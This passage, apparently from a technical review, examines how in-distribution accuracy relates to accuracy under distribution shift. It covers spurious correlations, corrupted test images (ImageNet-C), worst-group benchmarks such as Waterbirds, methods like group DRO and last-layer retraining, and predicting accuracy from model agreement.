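For example, suppose 100 nuisance weights all have size 0.1, the shift moves each feature by an average of 0.25 against its weight, σ is 0.5, and the highest score is 1.5. Then Γ = 2, and at least 86% of the examples labelled positive change class. With 200 such weights, more than 99.99% do.

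The theorem doesn't include label noise, but a separate result shows that noise can force at least one nuisance weight to be large in the smallest weights that fit the noisy labels exactly. Sanyal and colleagues also relax the condition on margins, so that the bound applies only to the share of examples with small scores.

A simulation with one core feature and 299 nuisance features tested the theory. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to fit. When all the labels were correct, larger training sets raised both.

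This simulation is weaker evidence than it looks because Sanyal and colleagues made a new shift for each trained classifier, always directed against that classifier's own nuisance weights, whereas a real shift is the same for every model. Miller and colleagues broke the linear trend with a similarly targeted shift. When Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from the weights, the correlation stayed negative up to an angle of about 45° and then became more positive. A random direction in 299 dimensions would be at close to 90° to the weights. The satellite experiment doesn't have this problem because all its networks had the same test set.

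### Planted backgrounds in audio

A planted feature can greatly reduce accuracy and still leave the ranking of models mostly intact. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) tested few-shot classification, where a model labels clips of new sounds after receiving one or five labelled examples of each. They mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells, set 8 decibels quieter, and kept 16,378 of 50,116 mixtures after checking them by ear. In the ID tasks, the labelled examples of a sound and the clips to classify have the same backgrounds. In the OOD tasks, the backgrounds change and can also occur with the other sounds.

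With five labelled clips per sound and a small four-layer network, all 26 methods were less accurate OOD than ID, by 1 to 13 points. With one clip per sound, the losses were smaller, and three methods scored slightly higher OOD than ID. Louder backgrounds widened the gap. Accuracy on clips with no background fell between the ID and OOD results, which suggests that matching backgrounds had inflated ID accuracy.

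Yet across the 26 methods with five clips, the Pearson correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.96. ID accuracy ranges from 48% to 82%, and these differences in general quality outweigh the differences in how much the methods rely on the background.

Among strong models, ID accuracy was a less reliable guide to OOD accuracy. Abu Ayoub and colleagues combined CLAP, a large pretrained audio model, with eleven classification methods. ID accuracy ranged only from 94.8% to 97.4%, while OOD accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 95.7%. BPA's ID accuracy was 0.6 points higher than BD-CSPN's, but its OOD accuracy was about 6 points lower. They say a new background changes the length of the vector that represents a clip more than its direction. Methods that compare vectors by distance therefore lose more accuracy than many of those that compare directions or use similarities among the unlabelled clips.

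### Planted patterns in language-model training

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to post-training, the stage that teaches a language model to give useful answers. They trained Llama models of three sizes with three methods, planting patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, and tested the models on a wider range of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers, while DPO and KTO also use examples of bad ones. The table shows some of the accuracies at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three sizes.

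| Task and planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text; good answers contain a set word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Questions about a text; the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Arithmetic; good solutions contain a set word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Arithmetic; all correct results lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |

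The set words had almost no effect on accuracy. They may still have affected what the models wrote, since an answer can be correct despite containing an unnecessary word. Training on "no answer" lowered accuracy far more, especially with SFT, but a model that learns to decline questions isn't using a misleading clue to find the answer. The restricted arithmetic results even came with higher accuracy for SFT.

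Shuieh and colleagues compared models trained at two levels of contamination on the same wider set of test questions. They didn't report accuracy on held-out questions with the planted pattern, so their results show how contamination changes OOD accuracy but not whether the models with the highest ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

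## Test images corrupted on purpose

The experiments in the previous section changed the training data. Researchers can also train on ordinary photographs and damage only the test images, for example by adding random noise. The animal, the background and the label stay the same, but for some kinds of damage, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly.

The standard test sets are ImageNet-C and its smaller counterpart CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to existing test images:

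- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) let developers tune their models without using the main 15. Each corruption has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to nearly destroying the picture. Where possible, the corruption varies between images at the same level, so two foggy images have different fog patterns.

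A given level of fog may be much harder than the same level of brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same levels).

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. On clean ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet. Its corruption error is 57% for brightness, 66% for fog, 80% for Gaussian noise and 89% for frosted glass. The ResNet-50 keeps nearly all of its advantage over AlexNet on brighter or darker pictures, but less than half of it on noisy ones.

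A model can also rank higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% compared with 23.9%) but a lower mean corruption error (73.4% compared with 76.7%).

### Which corruptions keep the linear trend

Miller and colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy instead of corruption error and made a separate plot for each corruption. The table shows how well a line on the probit scale fitted the models trained on CIFAR-10.

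| Change to the CIFAR-10 test images | R² |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0.990 |
| Snow, frost, defocus blur, spatter, elastic stretching, saturation | above 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.940 |
| Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the images | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction | 0.44 |

*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also reports a weak trend for Gaussian noise. Among networks with 92% to 95% ID accuracy, accuracy on the noisy images ranged from about 10% (chance with ten classes) to 50%.

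The trends are generally cleaner on ImageNet-C. Miller and colleagues write in their main text that the trend for each corruption is closer to linear there than on CIFAR-10-C, though in their appendix they claim this only for "many" corruptions. They don't explain the difference between the datasets. But Taori and colleagues had already found ImageNet-C corruptions with no clear trend, and Kim and colleagues report an R² of at most 0.4 for shot noise.

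Noise is also among the most damaging corruptions. *Test-time Correlation Alignment* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50, tested on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, reaches 59.1% accuracy for brightness, 24.0% for fog and 3.0% for Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 is a 2016 design, so newer vision models may do better. Results for one network also can't show whether ID accuracy predicts how much accuracy is lost to corruption.

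### Noise that matches the images

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment Miller and colleagues designed to find out why accuracy under Gaussian noise doesn't follow the trend. Gaussian noise usually adds an independent random number to every pixel value, so it has the same variance in every direction (that is, for every possible pattern of pixels).

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs differ much more in their broad areas of light and dark than in the fine contrasts between neighbouring pixels. The covariance of a set of images describes how much the pixel values vary and which of them vary together.

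Miller and colleagues drew a second kind of Gaussian noise with the covariance of the CIFAR-10 images and a similar overall magnitude. They tested the same models on both noisy versions of the test set. R² was 0.44 with the equal-variance noise and 0.93 with the matched noise. Since the models and photographs were the same, the difference must come from the structure of the noise.

Another possible explanation is that two kinds of noise with the same magnitude can lower accuracy by different amounts. Matched noise consists mostly of broad variations, which standard networks tolerate better than fine ones. If matched noise lowered accuracy less, that may be part of the reason the points stayed closer to a line.

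### Why equal noise hurts classifiers unequally

Miller and colleagues had predicted the result from a linear classifier on Gaussian data. If the two classes are cows and camels, their features have means μ and −μ, respectively, and the same covariance Σ. The classifier has weights θ and labels a feature vector x "cow" when θᵀx is positive.

1. On the original data, Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ). The numerator is the signal that the classifier picks up, and the denominator is the noise.
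2. Adding noise with variance s² in every direction leaves the signal alone and changes the denominator to √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²).
3. Therefore Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) / √(1 + s²‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ).
4. The last fraction differs between classifiers unless the original data vary equally in every direction. It is largest for classifiers that rely on directions in which the original data vary little, because the added noise is large there by comparison.
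5. If the noise instead multiplies the whole covariance by a constant c, then Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) / √c for every classifier. The points fall exactly on a line.

For example, let the shape score of a cow have mean 1 and variance 1, and let a score for the fine texture of its coat have mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Camels have the opposite means. Either score alone gives 84.1% ID accuracy, because the texture score's mean and standard deviation are both ten times smaller. The table compares two kinds of noise with the same total variance. One adds 0.25 to the variance of each score, and the other adds variance in proportion to each score's original variance.

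| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, equal noise | OOD accuracy, proportional noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 84.1% | 81.4% | 79.3% |
| Texture only | 84.1% | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Best ID combination of both | 92.1% | 64.9% | 87.6% |

Equal noise barely affects the shape score but overwhelms the texture score. The two classifiers with the same ID accuracy then differ by nearly 24 points, and the one with the highest ID accuracy falls well below the shape-only classifier. Proportional noise also lowers accuracy but doesn't change the ranking.

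Miller and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation with 500 features, ten of which had a hundredth of the variance of the others. Classifiers that put large weights on those ten did better on ID data, and adding equal noise to every feature broke the trend between ID and OOD accuracy. The models with high OOD accuracy had a strong penalty on ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, a moderate penalty of this kind made the model more dependent on the background, so whether the penalty helps depends on the shift.

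This is a second way the trend can break, and it doesn't require a spurious feature like the grass behind a cow. The texture of the coat belongs to the animal, and its relation to the label is the same on average after the shift. The two ways aren't sharply distinct, however. A feature with enough noise becomes nearly uninformative, and the earlier cow classifier also lost accuracy when its ground score only became noisier.

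### Checking the explanation inside deep networks

The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute, even though the network as a whole is not linear in the pixels. Kim and colleagues used this to test the Gaussian account. They used cosine similarity to compare the mean and covariance of each class's features on clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. A similarity of 1 would mean that the noise had changed only the scale.

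The comparison was made before and after test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model using unlabelled images from the shifted data. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale features using averages stored during training. The simplest adaptation method, BN_Adapt, recalculates these averages on the new images.

| | Without adaptation | With BN_Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of feature means | 0.69 | 0.99 |
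| Similarity of feature covariances | 0.75 | 0.97 |

After adaptation, the linear trend returned, with R² close to 1. The theory predicts the slope of the line from the change in scale, and the predicted slope of 0.751 was close to the measured 0.758. This agreement is good evidence that the Gaussian account applies beyond toy data. But adaptation aligned the means as well as the covariances, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of covariance. Kim and colleagues don't claim a complete theoretical explanation.

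Adaptation does not reliably restore the accuracy lost to corruption. *Test-time Correlation Alignment* (2025) reports that a vision transformer adapted with a method called TIPI reached 56.8% accuracy on Gaussian noise but only 1.9% on snow.

### High and low frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, give a related explanation based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to the image it is strongest in the fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

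This account agrees with the covariance account because photographs vary least in their fine detail. It also adds evidence that networks use such detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on pictures that kept only the high frequencies. People can barely see anything in these pictures, yet the models reached 50% accuracy.

Researchers measured how sensitive networks are to each frequency by adding disturbances of a fixed size, one frequency at a time, to CIFAR-10 test images. A network with ordinary training was highly sensitive to disturbances at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noisy images were much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest.

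### Training on corrupted images

Adding noise to the training images is a simple way to make a network rely less on fine detail. Yin and colleagues compared several versions of one CIFAR-10 network. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severity levels. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because these are also test corruptions.

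| Version of the network | Clean images | Shot noise | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 67.7% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise added in training | 93.7% | 92.3% | 71.9% | 82.9% |
| Filter that removes the lowest frequencies | 93.8% | 53.7% | 88.1% | 67.5% |
| Filter that removes the highest frequencies | 92.4% | 74.5% | 81.9% | 83.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |

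Training with noise lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.6 points and raised it by almost 25 points on images with shot noise. On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, the network moves up steeply and slightly to the left. On ImageNet, accuracy similarly fell by about 2 points on clean images and rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on images with Gaussian noise. The drop in clean accuracy can be larger. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), training methods that remove high-frequency features can reduce clean accuracy considerably.

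The noise-trained network and the one without the lowest frequencies have almost the same ID accuracy, but the noise-trained network is 39 points better on shot noise and 16 points worse on fog. No function of ID accuracy could predict both networks' results, even on fog, where Miller and colleagues' models followed a line with an R² of 0.99. That line can therefore give wrong predictions for models deliberately made to rely on different frequencies.

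Frequency doesn't explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same strength at each frequency as fog, its accuracy on foggy images at the highest severity was 46%, compared with 74% for ordinary training. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than the low frequencies, which make up most of a natural image.

The gains also depend on how closely the training changes resemble the test corruptions. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance as a distance between the features of transformed images. Training changes closer to a corruption gave better accuracy on it. Several methods that did well on ImageNet-C lost much of their robustness on corruptions chosen to look different from those in the benchmark. *Disentangling Safe and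 Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes such gains as overfitting to particular corruptions. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that the training changes happened to resemble its corruptions.

Corrupted images are an uncertain substitute for photographs from a new place. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that a model can be robust to the usual corruptions without being robust to natural shifts. It found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, so a developer who relies on such a test has to choose corruptions that suit the setting where the model will be used.

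## Worst-group and average accuracy on benchmarks with labelled groups

Some benchmarks record a likely spurious feature for every example, such as the background of a photograph. Researchers can then group the data by combination of label and feature value and measure accuracy on each group. The lowest group accuracy is called the worst-group accuracy.

If new data contain the same groups in different proportions, accuracy on the new data is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the OOD accuracy under the least favourable change in proportions. ID accuracy is the average weighted by the training proportions.

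### Four benchmarks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". In the training data, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

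| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set. A model could misclassify half of a group this small and lose only 0.6 points of average accuracy.

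In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy on the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by the training proportions when they calculate the average, so the average is still an ID accuracy.

They also defined groups in two existing datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond. The recorded attribute is gender, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Only about 2% of the men are blond, compared with about 24% of the women. Gender alone therefore can't identify blond hair, but a model can use it as evidence that a man isn't blond.

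In MultiNLI, a model reads a pair of sentences and has to tell whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a negation word in the second sentence predicts a contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, pairs whose second sentence follows from the first despite containing a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

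The task in CivilComments is to recognize toxic online comments. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes 16 groups, each pairing a label (toxic or non-toxic) with one of eight identities a comment may mention: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A model that treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity will misclassify many harmless comments about these people.

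### Training for the worst group

Because ERM averages over all the examples, a group with 1% of them has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss:

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average training loss on group g. The version that Sagawa and colleagues introduced keeps a number for each group that determines how much its examples count. At each training step, it raises this number for groups with high loss and then adjusts the model. The method needs group labels during training but not when the model is in use.

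Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO, using ResNet-50 for the images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for the sentences. The table gives test accuracies. A strong penalty on the squared weights and a short training run are both forms of regularization, which here keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

| Dataset and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
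|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, short run | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, short run | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
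| MultiNLI, short run | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group, so the highest group loss was already close to zero and group DRO could barely reduce it. The networks failed on the small groups only at test time. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 17 points even without extra regularization.

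A regularized network must misclassify some training examples, and the objective determines which ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM reached 35.7% training accuracy on the worst group, while group DRO reached 97.5%. Regularization without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised ERM's average accuracy by a point but lowered its worst-group accuracy by about three, so a developer who tuned the penalty for average accuracy would have reduced worst-group accuracy.

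Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing, because a network can more easily memorize a few examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

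In a final comparison, they tuned each method separately and included upweighting, which samples every group equally often.

| Dataset | ERM, average / worst | Upweighting, average / worst | Group DRO, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

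Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick ERM on all three datasets and get worst-group accuracy 11 to 41 points lower than with group DRO. On Waterbirds, the methods with higher average accuracy had lower worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, upweighting was worse than ERM on both measures, so lower average accuracy does not always come with higher worst-group accuracy.

Group DRO requires someone to identify the spurious feature, but the labels don't have to be exact. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with one for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

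### Larger models and memorized minorities

Networks that fit all their training data did badly on small groups in these experiments. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether making a model larger makes it do worse on small groups. They used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that every group counts equally.

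The CelebA experiments varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments kept a pretrained network fixed and varied the classifier, which computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from the network's output.

| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error | Worst-group error once models fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6%, at width 1 | rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6%, with 90 features | 42.4% at best |

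Average ID error fell as the models grew. With reweighted training, however, the larger models had lower worst-group accuracy than the best small ones, so increasing model size produced an inverse correlation between ID and worst-group accuracy. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

The explanation is that training tends towards solutions with small weights, and each memorized image requires extra weight, so a model tends to learn the solution that requires less memorization. A large model can memorize a difficult training image by using random details that don't recur elsewhere. On Waterbirds, it could classify by background and memorize the 240 images with the wrong background, or classify by the bird and memorize every image in which the bird is hard to recognize. If 10% of the birds were hard to recognize, the second option would mean memorizing about 480 images, so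 the model would use the background.

A small model can't memorize 240 images. Reweighting gives the two small groups half the total loss, so the model can't reach a low loss without learning something about the birds.

Sagawa and colleagues made this argument precise for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of noise features that it can use for memorizing. Suppose n_min of the n training examples have a spurious feature that disagrees with the label, and σ² is the typical squared length of an example's noise features. For some constants a, b and c, they proved that

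- some classifier that ignores the core feature fits all the data with ‖w‖² ≤ a + b·n_min/σ²
- every classifier that ignores the spurious feature and fits all the data has ‖w‖² ≥ c·n/σ².

The first bound grows only with the size of the minority, while the second grows with the size of the whole training set. If the minority is small enough, the solution with the smallest weights uses the spurious feature. This resembles Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew, except that the core feature is noisy here, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorize the examples it would otherwise get wrong.

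Under the full theorem, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, while a model without noise features can stay below one-quarter. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, compared with 19 on Waterbirds, so it proves that the effect can occur but does not predict its size on real images. A simulation with a ratio of 9 to 1 gave a similar pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while that of large models levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error when the groups were equally large or when the spurious features carried no signal.

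Reweighting can't prevent this in the linear model. Once a classifier can fit all the data, long training without a penalty leads to the max-margin solution whatever weights the examples have. Discarding data does help, because it leaves fewer images that a model would have to memorize if it used the core feature.

Sagawa and colleagues removed images at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Among models trained on these subsets, larger ones had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large model trained on the subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted small model, and the two models had about the same average error. The balance of groups in the training data therefore partly determines whether average and worst-group accuracy rise together as models grow.

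### Retraining only the last layer

A network can fail on waterbirds in a forest because it never learned to recognize waterbirds, or because it recognizes them but gives more weight to the trees. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these explanations by testing ResNet-50 networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with ERM on versions of Waterbirds.

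| Training images with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained on Waterbirds without any mismatched backgrounds recognized the birds almost as well as the others when the background was grey. Its errors on ordinary backgrounds therefore came mainly from how it combined the features.

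If so, changing the weights in the last layer should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues called their procedure deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Train a new last layer, a logistic regression, on held-out data with equal numbers from every group.

The table compares this with ERM and group DRO. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy.

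| Benchmark | ERM | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Retraining the last layer roughly matched group DRO on three benchmarks and came within 3 points of it on MultiNLI. It needs group labels only for the held-out data, but it uses these data to train weights, while group DRO uses them only to choose settings.

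The good bird features could have come from ImageNet pretraining, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. Each image had an easy spurious feature in its top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder core feature in its bottom half. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining the last layer recovered the core feature almost perfectly. At 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero before retraining. Retraining still recovered the core feature well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. A network can therefore fail to learn a core feature properly when that feature is much harder than the spurious one and the spurious one matches the label in every training image.

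### What in-distribution accuracy measures on these benchmarks

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% with ERM and 90.0% with group DRO. After retraining, methods designed for group robustness beat ERM by at most 1 or 2 points on any of the six datasets. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from better weights in the last layer.

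This also helps explain the effect of size on Waterbirds. In that experiment, the pretrained network stayed fixed and only the classifier on top of it grew, so the larger models received the same information about the birds as the smaller ones.

Izmailov and colleagues then plotted worst-group accuracy against average accuracy for 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, covering many architectures and types of pretraining. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, and average accuracy did little to distinguish them. The same was true of the best models on CelebA, which had worst-group accuracies between 40% and 50%. A ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 51%, with an average accuracy of 95.45%, while a much larger ConvNext network had a higher average accuracy, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy.

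After last-layer retraining, the points on both datasets lay close to a rising line, and the models with the highest average accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy. On these benchmarks, ID accuracy is therefore a good guide to how well a model's features capture the core feature, but it doesn't reliably show how much weight the last layer gives those features. A developer with a small balanced dataset can choose a model by ID accuracy and then correct its last layer, but choosing this way is much riskier without such data.

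On satellite images grouped by world region and on chest X-rays, Izmailov and colleagues found a roughly linear trend between average and worst-group accuracy before retraining. Retraining did little for the X-ray models, which suggests that their last layers already weighted the features well.

Large networks can also do well on small groups without retraining or reweighting. A ConvNext Large network reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ordinary training. A larger network therefore need not be worse on small groups, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the network was also pretrained on much more data than the usual ResNet-50.

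Performance on Waterbirds depends so much on pretraining that the benchmark barely tests what a network learns by training on it. Izmailov and colleagues kept the pretrained networks fixed and fitted only a last layer to balanced data. A ResNet-50 reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, and ConvNext Large reached 94.0%, compared with 94.3% when it was also trained on Waterbirds. ConvNext Large had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, which included many of the same kinds of bird. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main measure of how well a method learns features.

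Which methods work also depends on the benchmark. Upweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and by 36 on CelebA but lowered it slightly on MultiNLI. A strong weight penalty was essential for group DRO on the image datasets when training ran for a long time, but it didn't help BERT. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, improved the features on Waterbirds and CelebA but not on the satellite images, where worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining was 30% with MixUp and 42% with unmodified training images. A method's success on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence that it will handle a different spurious feature.

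### A curve instead of a line

Liang and colleagues tested the moon-shaped curve from their simulation on real images. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. Three datasets had a spurious correlation:

- **Cats and dogs:** 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors.
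- **Waterbirds:** 80% of the birds in each class had the matching background.
- **Things that move by air or land:** 90% of the air images showed planes rather than birds, and 90% of the land images showed horses rather than cars.

In the other three, one kind of image was rare but unrelated to the label. For example, in PACS, two-thirds of each class's training images were photographs and one-third were cartoons.

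Liang and colleagues compared accuracy on a majority and a minority subpopulation, such as all indoor photographs and all outdoor ones. These subpopulations are broader than the groups in the rest of this section because each contains both labels. In every dataset, the points followed a curve on ordinary axes, as they would even if the trend were linear on the probit scale. On the probit scale, the three datasets without a spurious correlation gave nearly straight lines, but the three with one still gave curves.

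To test the cause, the researchers fixed the dataset size at 10,000 images of planes, birds, cars and horses, with 5,000 in each class and constant numbers of vehicles and animals. They varied only how strongly the label correlated with whether the image showed a vehicle. The curve bent further as this correlation grew. The bend also appeared with and without pretraining, and with group DRO and two other methods meant to improve robustness.

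On part of the curve, models with higher accuracy on the majority had lower accuracy on the minority, and on the rest both rose together. A plot of OOD against ID accuracy can hide the falling part. In their main set-up, the ID test data are 90% majority and 10% minority, and the OOD test data are half of each:

- ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy
- OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

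Suppose minority-group accuracy changes by s points for each one-point gain in majority-group accuracy. ID accuracy then changes by 0.9 + 0.1s points and OOD accuracy by 0.5 + 0.5s points.

| Change in minority accuracy, s | Change in ID accuracy | Change in OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.95 | +0.75 |
| −0.5 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| −1 | +0.80 | 0 |
| −2 | +0.70 | −0.50 |

The slope of minority against majority accuracy changes sign at s = 0, but the slope of OOD against ID accuracy changes sign only at s = −1. Between these points, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, even though their accuracy on the minority is lower. Liang and colleagues recommend that developers choosing among many models plot accuracy separately for each subpopulation.

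### Predicting accuracy without labels

All these measurements require labelled data from each group. A developer who has only unlabelled data from the new setting can instead use agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a linear trend, the agreement between pairs of networks often follows a line with the same slope and intercept. The developer can fit this line without OOD labels and use it to predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

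The method worked almost perfectly on Liang and colleagues' three datasets without spurious correlations. On the other three, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so the method overestimated the models' accuracy. They attribute this to models learning the same spurious feature and therefore making the same mistakes. For example, two classifiers that distinguish cows from camels, each with 60% accuracy, would agree on 52% of photographs if their errors were independent. If both relied on the ground in the photographs and made all the same errors, they would agree on every photograph but still be right on only 60%.

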